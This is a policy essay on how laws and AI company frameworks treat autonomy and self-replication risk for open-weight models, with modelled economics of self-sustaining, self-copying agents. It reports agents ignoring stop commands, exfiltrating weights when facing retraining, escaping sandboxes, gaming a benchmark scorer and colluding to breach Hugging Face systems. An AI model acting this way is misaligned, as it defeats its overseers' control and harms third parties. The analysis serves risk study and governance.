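California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closer to addressing autonomy than any federal rule now in force. It applies to frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. The law does not exempt open weights. It defines deployment as making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes publishing it for download.

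Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, which can appear in a model card. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and courts can impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties.

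To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

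Autonomy is relevant to two of these three routes, so a large developer has to consider it before an open release. However, the law does not cover most of what a self-sustaining agent might do. An agent that earned enough to rent a server, copied itself twice and ignored every instruction to stop would have evaded control, but it would not pose a catastrophic risk under the law unless it could realistically cause mass casualties or enormous damage.

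The law's wording also fits hosted models better than downloaded ones. Once a company has published a model's weights, it has no control over the copies, so they can't evade its control. The user may still control a copy, but a user who deliberately sets an agent loose has arguably not lost control of it. The law also makes it a reportable incident when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that increases catastrophic risk, but a developer will rarely learn that a downloaded copy has done this.

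An earlier, stricter version of New York's RAISE Act, which the state legislature passed in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm included at least 100 deaths or serious injuries from a model committing a crime with no meaningful human intervention. The bill's list of safety incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The bill also covered some smaller models that developers had trained to imitate frontier ones.

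Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases. It largely follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents, a shorter deadline than California's. California's legislature had passed a similar ban in SB 1047 in 2024, covering models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Under both states' current laws, a company could publish a highly autonomous model as long as it described the risks honestly and followed its own framework.

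### China

China's binding rules on generative AI date from 2023 and apply to both open and closed models. As CFG points out, they mostly concern content, intellectual property and users' rights, with less emphasis on testing what advanced models can do.

The AI Safety Governance Framework, guidance rather than law, was first issued by a national standards committee in September 2024 and focuses more on autonomy. The first version warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources by itself, replicate itself and try to take control from humans. Version 2.0, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. It also noted that flaws in open models can spread to products built on them and that criminals can use open models to train malicious ones. But it treated open release as a risk to manage and did not propose that developers withhold a model for being too autonomous.

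A third version followed in September 2026. It covers agent risks separately, from design and planning to tool use, memory and shutdown, according to 虎嗅网's *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the rules for agents. The commentary also describes government guidance from May 2026 that envisages digital identities and a registration platform for agents and requires them to stay within what the user authorised. These measures could work well for agents inside companies and payment systems, but someone who runs a downloaded model on private hardware can choose not to register it.

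Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that Chinese officials began closed-door talks in June 2026 about restricting foreign access to the country's best models, both open and closed. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export control catalogue, with comments open until 15 November. The catalogue bans exports of prohibited technologies and requires a licence to export restricted ones (CGTN, 2025). Under the commerce ministry's official notice (商务部, 2026), exporters must also register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. This requirement began immediately and lasts until the final rules take effect.

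The draft's limits appear in 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from the Chinese magazine *South Reviews*. A large model is restricted if it meets any one of three conditions: at least 10^26 training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the ten most capable models in the world. Agent technology is restricted if it meets any one of the following:

- **Planning.** The agent can break a job into a chain of at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy in dividing up the work and at least 90% success on the individual steps.
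- **Coordination.** At least 60 agents can work together at once, take no more than twice as long as a single agent and agree at least 85% of the time.
- **Tool use.** The agent can use at least 200 outside tools, choose the right one at least 90% of the time and succeed equally often when it combines three or more.

A further category covers agents that make fast decisions in changing situations and beat 90% of humans at standard strategy games.

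These are the most specific limits on autonomy in any of the rules discussed here, and they show that a government can write such limits into a regulation. However, they measure skill at office work and command tasks, and don't test whether an agent can pay for its own servers or copy itself. The planning limit is also easier to reach than it may look. An agent that succeeds on each step 90% of the time will finish a 20-step job only about 12% of the time (0.9^20), assuming the steps are independent and it never recovers from a mistake.

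Open releases avoid most of the restrictions. The ministry says it will grant automatic licences for making AI technology open source, with approval almost as soon as the developer applies, according to its explanation reproduced in 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The controls don't cover technology that is already public. A new model isn't public until the developer uploads it, so it seems the first release would need an automatic licence and later copies would need none.

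Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is above the size limit, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, is below it but ranks in the top ten. Both are exempt because their weights are already public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also above the size limit, but the exemption doesn't cover it because it is a closed model.

The draft is therefore stricter about private transfers than public ones. A Chinese company that installed a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would need a licence, and approval would be automatic only in lower-risk cases, such as using its own cloud abroad. If the company published the same weights, approval would be close to automatic. This makes sense for a government that wants to keep valuable technology from particular foreign buyers while promoting Chinese open models. As a precaution against autonomous agents it is backwards, because publication is the one form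 of transfer that nobody can undo. Requiring a licence, even an automatic one, would at least give the government an approval step that it could later make stricter.

The draft's outright bans cover narrower technologies, including AI that generates and alters malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists models trained on key sensitive national data and agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. An automatic licence presumably wouldn't cover these, since prohibited exports get no licence. If so, the draft would forbid the open release of a specialised malware generator but not of a general-purpose agent that could run for months by itself.

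The ministry gave safety as one of its reasons, including keeping AI under human control and keeping attack tools away from hostile groups. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also links the draft to competition with the United States and to official worries about cyberattacks by models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. The *South Reviews* article emphasises a business dispute over Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, Chinese regulators ordered the parties to cancel the deal. The dispute helps explain why the draft has such detailed limits for agents. The limits identify technology that China considers valuable, so they are poor evidence of how much autonomy would be dangerous.

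### Proposals for stricter rules

CFG's *Beyond the binary* (July 2025, republished February 2026) goes further than these laws by proposing tiered access. Most models would remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer would let only vetted researchers download it, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank do with their records. Other researchers could use a sandbox, a closed environment for running experiments on the model without receiving the weights. CFG accepts that some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

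Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and test methods. CFG suggests they use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system meets a defined standard. Developers would then have to show that an open release was safe enough, whereas the American state laws only require them to explain what they found. CFG doesn't expect existing models to be withdrawn, since many would probably pass as low-risk.

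CFG mainly discusses biological, chemical and cyber harms, and its controls suit these best. Vetting keeps weapons knowledge away from most people who would misuse it. It is less useful against an agent that escapes by accident, because a vetted, well-meaning researcher can still make a mistake. A sandbox would help more, since the operator could cut the agent off from the internet and any source of money.

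Other proposals do name replication or resource acquisition, but they aren't specifically about open weights. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing agreed on red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Taken literally, this would rule out publishing any model capable of autonomous replication, because whoever downloaded it could let it replicate without anyone else's approval. The statement included no test or cutoff for deciding when a model has that ability.

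A speaker at a Chinese computing conference in October 2026 proposed similar limits, under which an AI could use resources but not expand them on its own, and could use tools but not widen its own permissions (李, 2026, *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界*, *China Youth Daily*). These limits concern an agent's actions rather than its capabilities. A company can enforce them on agents it hosts by capping their budgets and access, but not on downloaded copies.

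## Why did biological and cyber uplift become the usual tests?

Autonomy was one of the main tests when AI companies began writing safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI both listed autonomous replication (an agent's ability to set up working copies of itself without human help) as a risk alongside weapons. Both have since demoted it. The advantages of weapons tests explain only part of this change, and the companies' reasons for it apply less well to open weights than to hosted models.

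### How replication entered and left the frameworks

The idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was then part of the Alignment Research Center under the name ARC Evals. It proposed "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a threat in July 2023, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). METR's researchers Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined it as the ability to do four things without help:

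- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its own weights and scaffold on new machines, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy has failed and try another.

The researchers wanted a threshold that would still limit the risk after someone had leaked or stolen the weights, so their definition doesn't require a model to escape from its developer. The definition therefore suits open releases, where an agent can download its own weights and anyone can fine-tune the model to survive better.

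Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave each of them 12 tasks. These ranged from easy ones, such as finding a password in a computer's files, to hard ones, such as a phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part. The agents finished only the easiest tasks. In one phishing attempt, an agent took more than a hundred actions but researched the wrong person, who had the same name as the student. The researchers judged these agents far from able to replicate themselves, but they couldn't rule it out for the next generation of models.

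That September, Anthropic (2023) made replication a formal threshold in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy named two general sources of catastrophic risk, "misuse" and "autonomy and replication". A model would need stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, if it substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe or succeeded on 50% of a list of replication tasks. Anthropic also counted any ability that extra training could bring out for less than 1% of the original training cost. Under ASL-3, the company had to make the weights hard for criminals to steal and have experts test the model for catastrophic risks before deployment.

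OpenAI likewise said, in its statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, that it would track risks including cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion, and autonomous replication and adaptation. Its first Preparedness Framework, published that December, had a category called Model Autonomy.

Anthropic changed course first. In October 2024, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the replication threshold with a "checkpoint", the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint leads to more tests and faster preparation of safeguards, but doesn't automatically require ASL-3. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer believed replication at the level it had first considered called for ASL-3.

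The same version added a threshold for automating AI research but set none for cyberattacks. Anthropic decided to keep assessing cyberattack capabilities instead, partly because defenders might benefit from them too.

OpenAI followed in April 2025, when its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split Model Autonomy into three parts. AI self-improvement became a "tracked" category, like biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity, meaning that it can hold up a release. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became "research" categories, which OpenAI studies without setting release thresholds. OpenAI said the threat models for these two were not yet mature enough.

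OpenAI also defined replication narrowly. It counts only if the agent causes severe harm without using abilities from the tracked categories, so an agent that spread by hacking would largely fall under the cybersecurity category.

Anthropic's third version, in February 2026, removed replication from its thresholds, as Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The change log describes a comprehensive rewrite and gives no separate reason for the removal. The July update, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misaligned AI in "high-stakes settings". The last is closest to the old replication threshold, but it concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets, mainly inside AI companies. It would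 not cover an agent paying for its own rented server.

OpenAI may revise its position again. In August 2026 it was preparing another version of its framework after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Companies still measure autonomy, but mostly as a factor in some other harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced the company's first model to reach the critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI's critical level for biology also covers a model that could use laboratory equipment to make a biological threat without human intervention.

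These decisions are weak evidence of whether a model that can replicate itself would be safe to publish. Anthropic sells access to its models and keeps the weights private, so its 2024 decision was about how strongly to guard a model and screen its users.

### Ease of measurement

An uplift trial needs a person who might do harm, a harmful result and a comparison group, and weapons provide all three. Anthropic imagined attackers with funding, up to a year to work and no special expertise, and compared what they could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. OpenAI imagines a novice with a basic technical background and uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Both baselines are fixed, unlike Meta's, which rises as new models come out.

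An agent acting alone has no user to assign to a trial. Evaluators can give it tasks directly, as METR did, but they still have to decide what score would indicate danger.

Weapons trials are less precise than they sound, though, because researchers can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon and instead test knowledge or harmless laboratory work. Anthropic admits that its comparison is hard to make.

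Difficulty of measurement also doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped its 2023 replication threshold. That threshold had a list of tasks and a pass mark, which made it more exact than the weapons threshold beside it. Anthropic dropped it because passing no longer seemed dangerous enough. By contrast, it has kept its threshold for automated research, even though it revised the definition in both April and July 2026 and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic evidently accepts a vague test when it takes the threat seriously.

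OpenAI's and Meta's explanations fit better, since both companies say work on replication is at too early a stage. But a company that sets no threshold also has less reason to pay for better tests, so the lack of thresholds may be partly why this work is still at an early stage.

### Existing laws

Biological weapons and hacking were illegal long before chatbots existed. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, and the UK's Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990. A company that tests for these uses doesn't have to persuade anyone that they are harmful, and it can get help from officials who already work on them. Meta says that finding certain kinds of new threats will necessarily involve government officials because they have the specialist knowledge.

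No comparable body of law covers autonomous agents. Existing laws apply if an agent steals money or breaks into a server. But running a program that does legitimate freelance work and rents its own server is not generally a crime, even if nobody is in charge of it.

Companies seem to respond when regulators name loss of control as a risk. OpenAI has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, and like the Code, it covers loss of control. But OpenAI still calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and that framework includes replication only as a research category.

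The law can't be the whole explanation either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all test whether their models can speed up AI research, even though using AI this way is legal.

### Harm that has already happened

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks, some of them using open models. Developers can study these attacks to check whether their tests measure the abilities that criminals use.

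This is a good reason to keep testing for cyber harm, but it came too late to explain why companies started. In April 2025, OpenAI said even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. The available precedents were attacks people had carried out without AI, such as the 1995 sarin release on the Tokyo subway.

There is now a precedent for harm from autonomous models too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal tests in which its models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The damage was far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is thousands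 of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Ordinary cyberattacks also fall far below that level, so if observed harm justifies a cyber test, this incident gives some support to an autonomy test.

### What customers pay for

A limit on weapons knowledge has fairly little effect on a developer's sales, because few customers need help growing a dangerous pathogen. But a low autonomy threshold could rule out the agents that developers most want to sell.

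Companies therefore have a financial reason to prefer weapons tests, although they don't cite it. This motive doesn't explain all their behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI kept thresholds for automated AI research, which is also very valuable to them. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards, eWeek reported. The pause was expensive and was about keeping agents contained, but it came only after a break-in and concerned training rather than publication.

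The commercial explanation also works better for some kinds of autonomy than others. Many customers want an agent that can work on their code overnight, but very few want one that opens its own bank account and copies itself to a server they don't know about. Developers would therefore lose less business from a threshold for replication than from one for long tasks, if evaluators could separate the two. Separating them may be hard because an agent needs many of the same skills for both.

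### Meta's four criteria

Meta considers a risk for its framework only if the risk meets four criteria, which can be used to check whether replication was left out for good reasons. OpenAI drew on these criteria for its own list and added a fifth, that tests can closely track the potential for harm.

In one scenario, a small group with little scientific skill uses a downloaded model to make and release a known biological weapon. In another, someone runs a downloaded model as an agent, gives it a few hundred dollars and tells it to keep running. The agent earns money online, rents servers and copies itself until nobody can find and stop every copy.

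| Criterion | What Meta requires | Biological weapon | Self-sustaining agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path to catastrophe, with a scenario that testers can simulate | Passes | Passes up to the point where copies survive; the path from there is unclear |
| Catastrophic | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm | Passes if the attack is large enough | Fails with a few copies; could pass with millions |
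| Net new | Not possible at that scale or cost, or for that actor, without general-purpose AI | Passes if the group would have failed without AI | Passes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or have no feasible way to remedy | Passes | Not instantaneous; Meta has no test of whether people could remedy it |

**Plausible.** OpenAI divides making a biological weapon into five stages, from idea to release, and tests whether a model can help with each. METR's four abilities similarly divide the agent's task, and testers can simulate them. For instance, Air and colleagues had open models hack deliberately vulnerable machines and install copies of themselves.

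It is harder to say how the surviving copies would cause a catastrophe. Kinniment and colleagues suggest ransomware, manipulation, paying people to commit crimes, and getting better at designing weapons. Any of these could happen, but an agent that can pay for its own computing won't necessarily do them.

Meta accepts the same gap in the parts of loss of control that it does test, where it assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow once an AI system stopped performing as intended. If it made that assumption about replication, the agent scenario would meet Meta's standard. OpenAI similarly tracks self-improvement even though it describes the possible consequences as hard to predict. Neither company explains why replication should have to meet a higher standard.

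Scale is the main reason to doubt that an autonomous agent would be catastrophic. If each copy stole $1,000 a month, a thousand copies would steal $12 million a year, which is a serious crime but nowhere near a catastrophe. Stealing $100 billion in a year would take more than eight million copies. Kinniment and colleagues consider populations of "thousands or millions", and whether the scenario counts as catastrophic depends on which is realistic. Copies that earned their money honestly might do no direct harm.

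A smaller population of copies could cause a catastrophe if the copies were good at hacking or making weapons, but the existing weapons and cyber tests should have flagged such a model before its release. This is a strong point in favour of the current approach.

The agent scenario is net new. Computer worms have copied themselves for decades, and criminals already run large networks of hijacked machines, but these programs can't take on paid work or invent a new plan when a hosting company closes their account. Meta judges newness against a world without general-purpose AI, so an earlier open model with the same abilities would not disqualify the scenario, although it would reduce the uplift in one of Meta's trials.

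Under one of Meta's criteria, a harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. A contagious pathogen can spread widely before anyone notices, and nobody can recall it. The agents would probably spread more slowly, and hosting companies could close their accounts and banks could freeze their money. Meta notes that harms which unfold gradually, or which people can partly remedy, may not meet this criterion, and it deals with them outside the framework.

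But defenders would have to disable every copy, as Air and colleagues point out, and open weights make this harder because a surviving agent can download the model again. In a few of their experiments, agents chose to fetch the weights from Hugging Face without being prompted to. A company could test how well defenders can handle this by hiding some copies across rented servers and giving a response team a week to remove them.

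The agent scenario therefore clearly passes one criterion and, if the population stays small, fails another. The other two depend on things Meta hasn't measured. Meta says it left replication out because the available tests are too immature, a reason that resembles OpenAI's fifth criterion more than any of Meta's four.

### Meta's claim about deployment

Even if replication met every criterion, it might not belong in a rule about open weights. If Meta is right that loss of control is about equally likely with any type of deployment, keeping the weights private does little to prevent it.

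A release threshold is a good tool for limiting weapons risk but a poor one for loss of control, because withholding a model's weights removes only the risk that publication would add. Suppose the chance of a biological attack is 0.1% if only the company's staff use the model and 2% if the company publishes it. Withholding the weights would remove 95% of that risk. If the chance of a loss of control is 2% in both cases, withholding the weights would leave that risk unchanged, and the public would lose the benefits of an open model. The company would have to address loss of control before it trained the model further or let its own staff rely on it.

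Good evidence supports Meta's claim. Anthropic expects sabotage by misaligned AI to be a concern first inside major AI companies. Agents there could influence how their successors are trained and distort the evidence about whether those successors are safe, which a copy on a stranger's computer has no opportunity to do.

Anthropic reached a related conclusion in May 2025, when it reconsidered which thieves its security had to stop. It found that its threat models for automated AI research generally involved AI systems sabotaging the company from within and did not depend on anyone stealing the weights. Theft and publication both give outsiders the weights, so if theft adds little to this risk, publication should too.

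The break-in at Hugging Face also supports Meta's position. OpenAI's models got past their controls during internal tests, so a rule about publishing weights would not have prevented the break-in.

The argument is stronger because companies use a model internally, and often sell access to it, before they publish the weights, as Meta did with Muse Spark 1.2. If that model had been likely to escape human control, it would have had months to do so before anyone applied a release threshold.

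A release threshold could even make things worse. A company could satisfy it by keeping a highly autonomous model private while running thousands of copies on its own research. This might reassure the public, but the riskiest use would continue, and independent researchers would lose the chance to study the weights.

Meta doesn't explain why it considers the probabilities similar, and similar probabilities don't imply similar harm once copies are beyond the company's reach. If replication is equally likely at every stage, a company needs a limit on it from the first internal use, but Meta has not set one for any stage.

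## What risk does an autonomous model pose that a weapons test would miss?

A weapons test would miss an agent that keeps running when nobody can stop it. Such an agent could pay for its computing through ordinary work, without building a weapon or attacking a network, so low scores in biology and hacking would not rule it out. Someone might launch one on purpose, an agent might keep running after its task or owner is gone, or an agent might act against its operator. Publishing the weights matters most in the first two cases and less in the third, which can begin inside the company that built the model.

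### Three ways to lose control of an agent

Some people would deliberately launch a self-sustaining agent, perhaps out of curiosity, ideology, malice or a hope of making money. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, compare such launches to the early days of Bitcoin, which also began as an experiment. They note that developers have already built partial versions of such agents, such as Truth Terminal, a chatbot that manages a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet.

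The agent would need a starting balance, a way to earn more, and companies willing to rent it servers without checking that it is a person. A cryptocurrency wallet helps because whoever holds the keys controls the money, and no bank has to approve the account.

The founder's ability to stop the agent depends on who holds the money. If every copy uses the founder's wallet, the founder can empty it. If each copy has its own wallet and sends the founder a share of its surplus, the founder profits but has less control. If the copies keep everything, the founder has neither profit nor control. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the founder to appear first. If so, early cases may leave payments that can be traced to a person.

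An agent can also end up running unsupervised without anyone intending it. Suppose a small firm sets up an agent to run an online shop, gives it a payment account and lets it renew its own server. The firm closes, nobody remembers to switch the agent off, and it keeps selling things and paying its bills. This agent needs much less skill than one deliberately launched to run on its own, because it already has accounts and money and doesn't have to hide or copy itself. The hosting company could stop it in a minute but has no reason to investigate a customer who pays on time.

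An agent running a forgotten shop is mostly a nuisance, but the risk becomes more serious if the business fails and the agent looks for other income. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to keep up its revenue may find that spam or fraud pays better than honest work, even if nobody designed it to break the law. Victims would then have no owner to complain to.

In the remaining case, the operator wants a job done within certain limits and the agent goes beyond them. Robert Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, argues that the main motive in mid-2026 was fairly mundane. Developers train models to finish tasks before a computing budget runs out, so an agent that takes extra resources is more likely to succeed and earn approval. Training can reinforce cheating each time it goes unnoticed.

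*Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) gives three examples of rogue agents from one month. An agent deleted a Meta safety director's emails in bulk and ignored her commands to stop. A Chinese agent diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Another agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code. Krueger calls this a pattern, but three anecdotes can't show how often agents disobey, since people were running a great many agents at the time.

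A disobedient agent needs only the access its operator gave it and a gap in the monitoring to cause harm. The operator can usually end the process, and the provider can too if the model is hosted. The danger grows if the agent sets up a copy of itself somewhere the operator can't reach before it is stopped.

### Levels of independence

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains itself by acquiring and spending resources, without ongoing human participation. They describe four levels leading to such an agent, each of which removes one of the ways people could stop it.

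| Level | What the agent can do | Who or what can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks, but a sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and money | The sponsor, by ending the process or cancelling its access |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Holds money and earns at least what it costs to run | The company that hosts it, whatever its balance |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Sets up copies on new machines and passes on its memory and keys | Defenders who remove copies faster than new ones start |
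| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also tests and installs changes to its own tools, code and strategy | No single company or administrator |

Most commercial agents are at level 1, and the forgotten shop is at level 2. At level 4, a founder could "launch and detach", meaning the agent would keep running no matter what the founder later wanted.

To reach level 2, an agent has to satisfy a financial condition:

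E[R] ≥ C_inference + C_tools + C_cloud + C_transactions + C_retries

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over a period such as a week. The costs include running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed work.

Two figures in the paper give a rough idea of how an agent's earnings might compare with its running costs. One developer reported that an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The developer of a different system, MiniMax M2.5, reports that it costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent that matched both figures would have about $32 a week left for other expenses. This is weak evidence that an agent can support itself, because the figures come from different systems and the earnings figure comes from a LinkedIn post.

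To reach level 3, the agent must also satisfy a persistence condition:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The population of copies grows only if new copies start faster than defenders remove existing ones. Suppose each copy starts an average of 0.20 new copies a day, and defenders remove 15% of copies a day. The population then grows by 5% a day and doubles in about 14 days. If each copy instead starts 0.15 new copies a day and defenders remove 20%, the population shrinks by 5% a day and halves in about 14 days. A modest improvement in defence can therefore determine whether the agents spread or disappear.

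Having to pay for computing makes the condition harder to meet. At a removal rate of 0.15 a day, a copy survives for about a week on average. Suppose each copy costs $24 a day to run and must pay for its successor's first week in advance, at $168. To start a new copy every five days, it would need about $34 a day beyond its own running cost, or roughly $400 a week in total. An agent that earned $200 a week would have $32 left after running costs, so it could afford a successor only about every five weeks. At the same removal rate, a population of such agents would halve in less than a week.

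An agent that breaks even can therefore keep one copy going, but in this example it needs about twice as much income to spread. An agent that steals computing power avoids most of the cost, which is one reason hacking skill matters.

A model that copies itself faster than its copies are removed can still die out. If removals are independent, a line that starts with one copy has a 75% chance of dying out when the copying rate is 0.20 and the removal rate is 0.15 (0.15/0.20). Starting with ten copies reduces this to about 6% (0.75^10). Real removals would often not be independent, because a hosting company that learned to recognise the agent could close hundreds of accounts in a day.

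These rates are invented, and real ones would change as the population grew. At a constant 5% a day, a thousand copies would become eight million in about six months, but long before then they would be competing with each other for paid work and rented chips, and defenders would be looking for them. Laboratory experiments can measure how often a model manages to copy itself, but not the removal rate, which depends on hosting companies, banks and police.

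Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. Agents accumulate small errors over long jobs, and when they modify themselves they can break things that used to work. The paper also cites a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects. That figure is from 2025, though, and the length of software tasks agents can complete has grown quickly since then.

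Some of the paper's replies to sceptics are stronger than others. Qu and colleagues argue convincingly that an agent wouldn't need to be good at everything, since one profitable niche would be enough. They also argue that control by cloud companies and governments would make such agents less common but could not prevent them. This is probably true, but a handful of agents would do little harm. In reply, they point to early malware and botnets, which looked marginal at first and had lasting effects. However, botnets did most of their damage after they had spread to many machines, so the number of agents still matters.

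### What open weights change

An agent built on a hosted model has to send a request to the provider each time it needs to decide what to do. It may have a thousand copies on rented servers around the world, but these are only scaffolds that all depend on one company. If the provider recognises them and closes their accounts, they all stop, and the removal rate could jump from 15% a day to nearly 100%.

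The agent could try to open new accounts or switch to another hosted model, and some services already let customers pay for models with cryptocurrency. But it would still depend on a provider unless it obtained its own model. An agent built on a closed model would normally have to copy out the weights. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Claude Opus 4 tried to do this in a controlled test when it was led to believe that a hostile actor would retrain it. Open release removes this step because anyone can download the weights.

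Once an agent runs on downloaded weights, the only outsiders who can still stop it are the companies that host its hardware, handle its payments, or connect it to the network. Each company sees only a small share of these agents, and none can remove them all.

| Case | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Someone launches a self-sustaining agent | The provider, even if the founder objects | The founder, if they kept control of the money or servers; otherwise the hosts |
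| An agent outlives its task or owner | The provider, perhaps without noticing, when it retires the model | The hosts, or anyone who inherits the passwords |
| An agent acts against its operator | The operator or the provider | The operator, until the agent sets up a copy elsewhere; then the hosts |

Providers regularly retire old models, which would stop an abandoned agent from running a shop unless it could switch to a newer model. Published weights can't be retired this way. Even if defenders removed every running copy, someone could download the weights and start again.

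In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe how control weakens as agents spread beyond a single organisation. An organisation that runs all the agents in a system can impose whatever controls it likes, while organisations that share a platform depend on common rules. No central authority governs persistent agents that operate over public infrastructure, and no existing actor is responsible for some of the risks. A self-sustaining agent running on downloaded weights would fall into this last category. A company that rents out servers might notice one suspicious customer, but nobody is responsible for counting the copies across all such companies.

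The hosts still have considerable power because relatively few companies rent out enough linked accelerators for a model as large as Kimi K3, although smaller open models need far less. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in automated server rentals, making fully automated sign-ups more expensive, and requiring proof of a human customer in sensitive cases. These measures don't depend on who made the model, so they would also help against agents on hosted models.

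The type of deployment may not affect the chance that an agent slips out of control, but it does affect the chance of recovering control afterwards. This counts against Meta's claim that loss of control is about equally likely with any type of deployment, because Meta's own definition covers only cases where people cannot regain control. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of slipping out of control either way. If a provider then fails to stop it 5% of the time, the chance of a lasting loss of control is 0.1%. If outside hosts fail 40% of the time, the chance is 0.8%. Open release also lets people whom a provider would have cut off launch agents deliberately.

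The answer works well for replication and for abandoned agents, where the main question is whether anyone can turn off the copies. It works only partly for disobedient agents, because most of them never leave machines that their operator controls. It doesn't work for sabotage inside an AI company, because being able to turn an agent off doesn't help if nobody knows there is a reason to. Meta's definition also excludes systems that couldn't have a large effect on the world, such as a few copies running a web shop.

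A release threshold for autonomy could reduce part of the risk, but companies would still need limits on what they do with a model before release. An incident in July 2026 showed how serious the risk at that stage can be.

### The Hugging Face incident

That month, OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI gave each agent its own sandbox without direct internet access and intended to keep the agents apart. To measure the models' full ability, it reduced their refusals and left out the safeguards that its customers' models have. Most of the agents involved in the incident ran on a closed research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI (2026) says it never meant to release this model. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

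Some of the benchmark's tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents that got stuck on them began looking for ways to trick the scoring program. While doing so, they found traces of other agents in a shared software store and began leaving messages there. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

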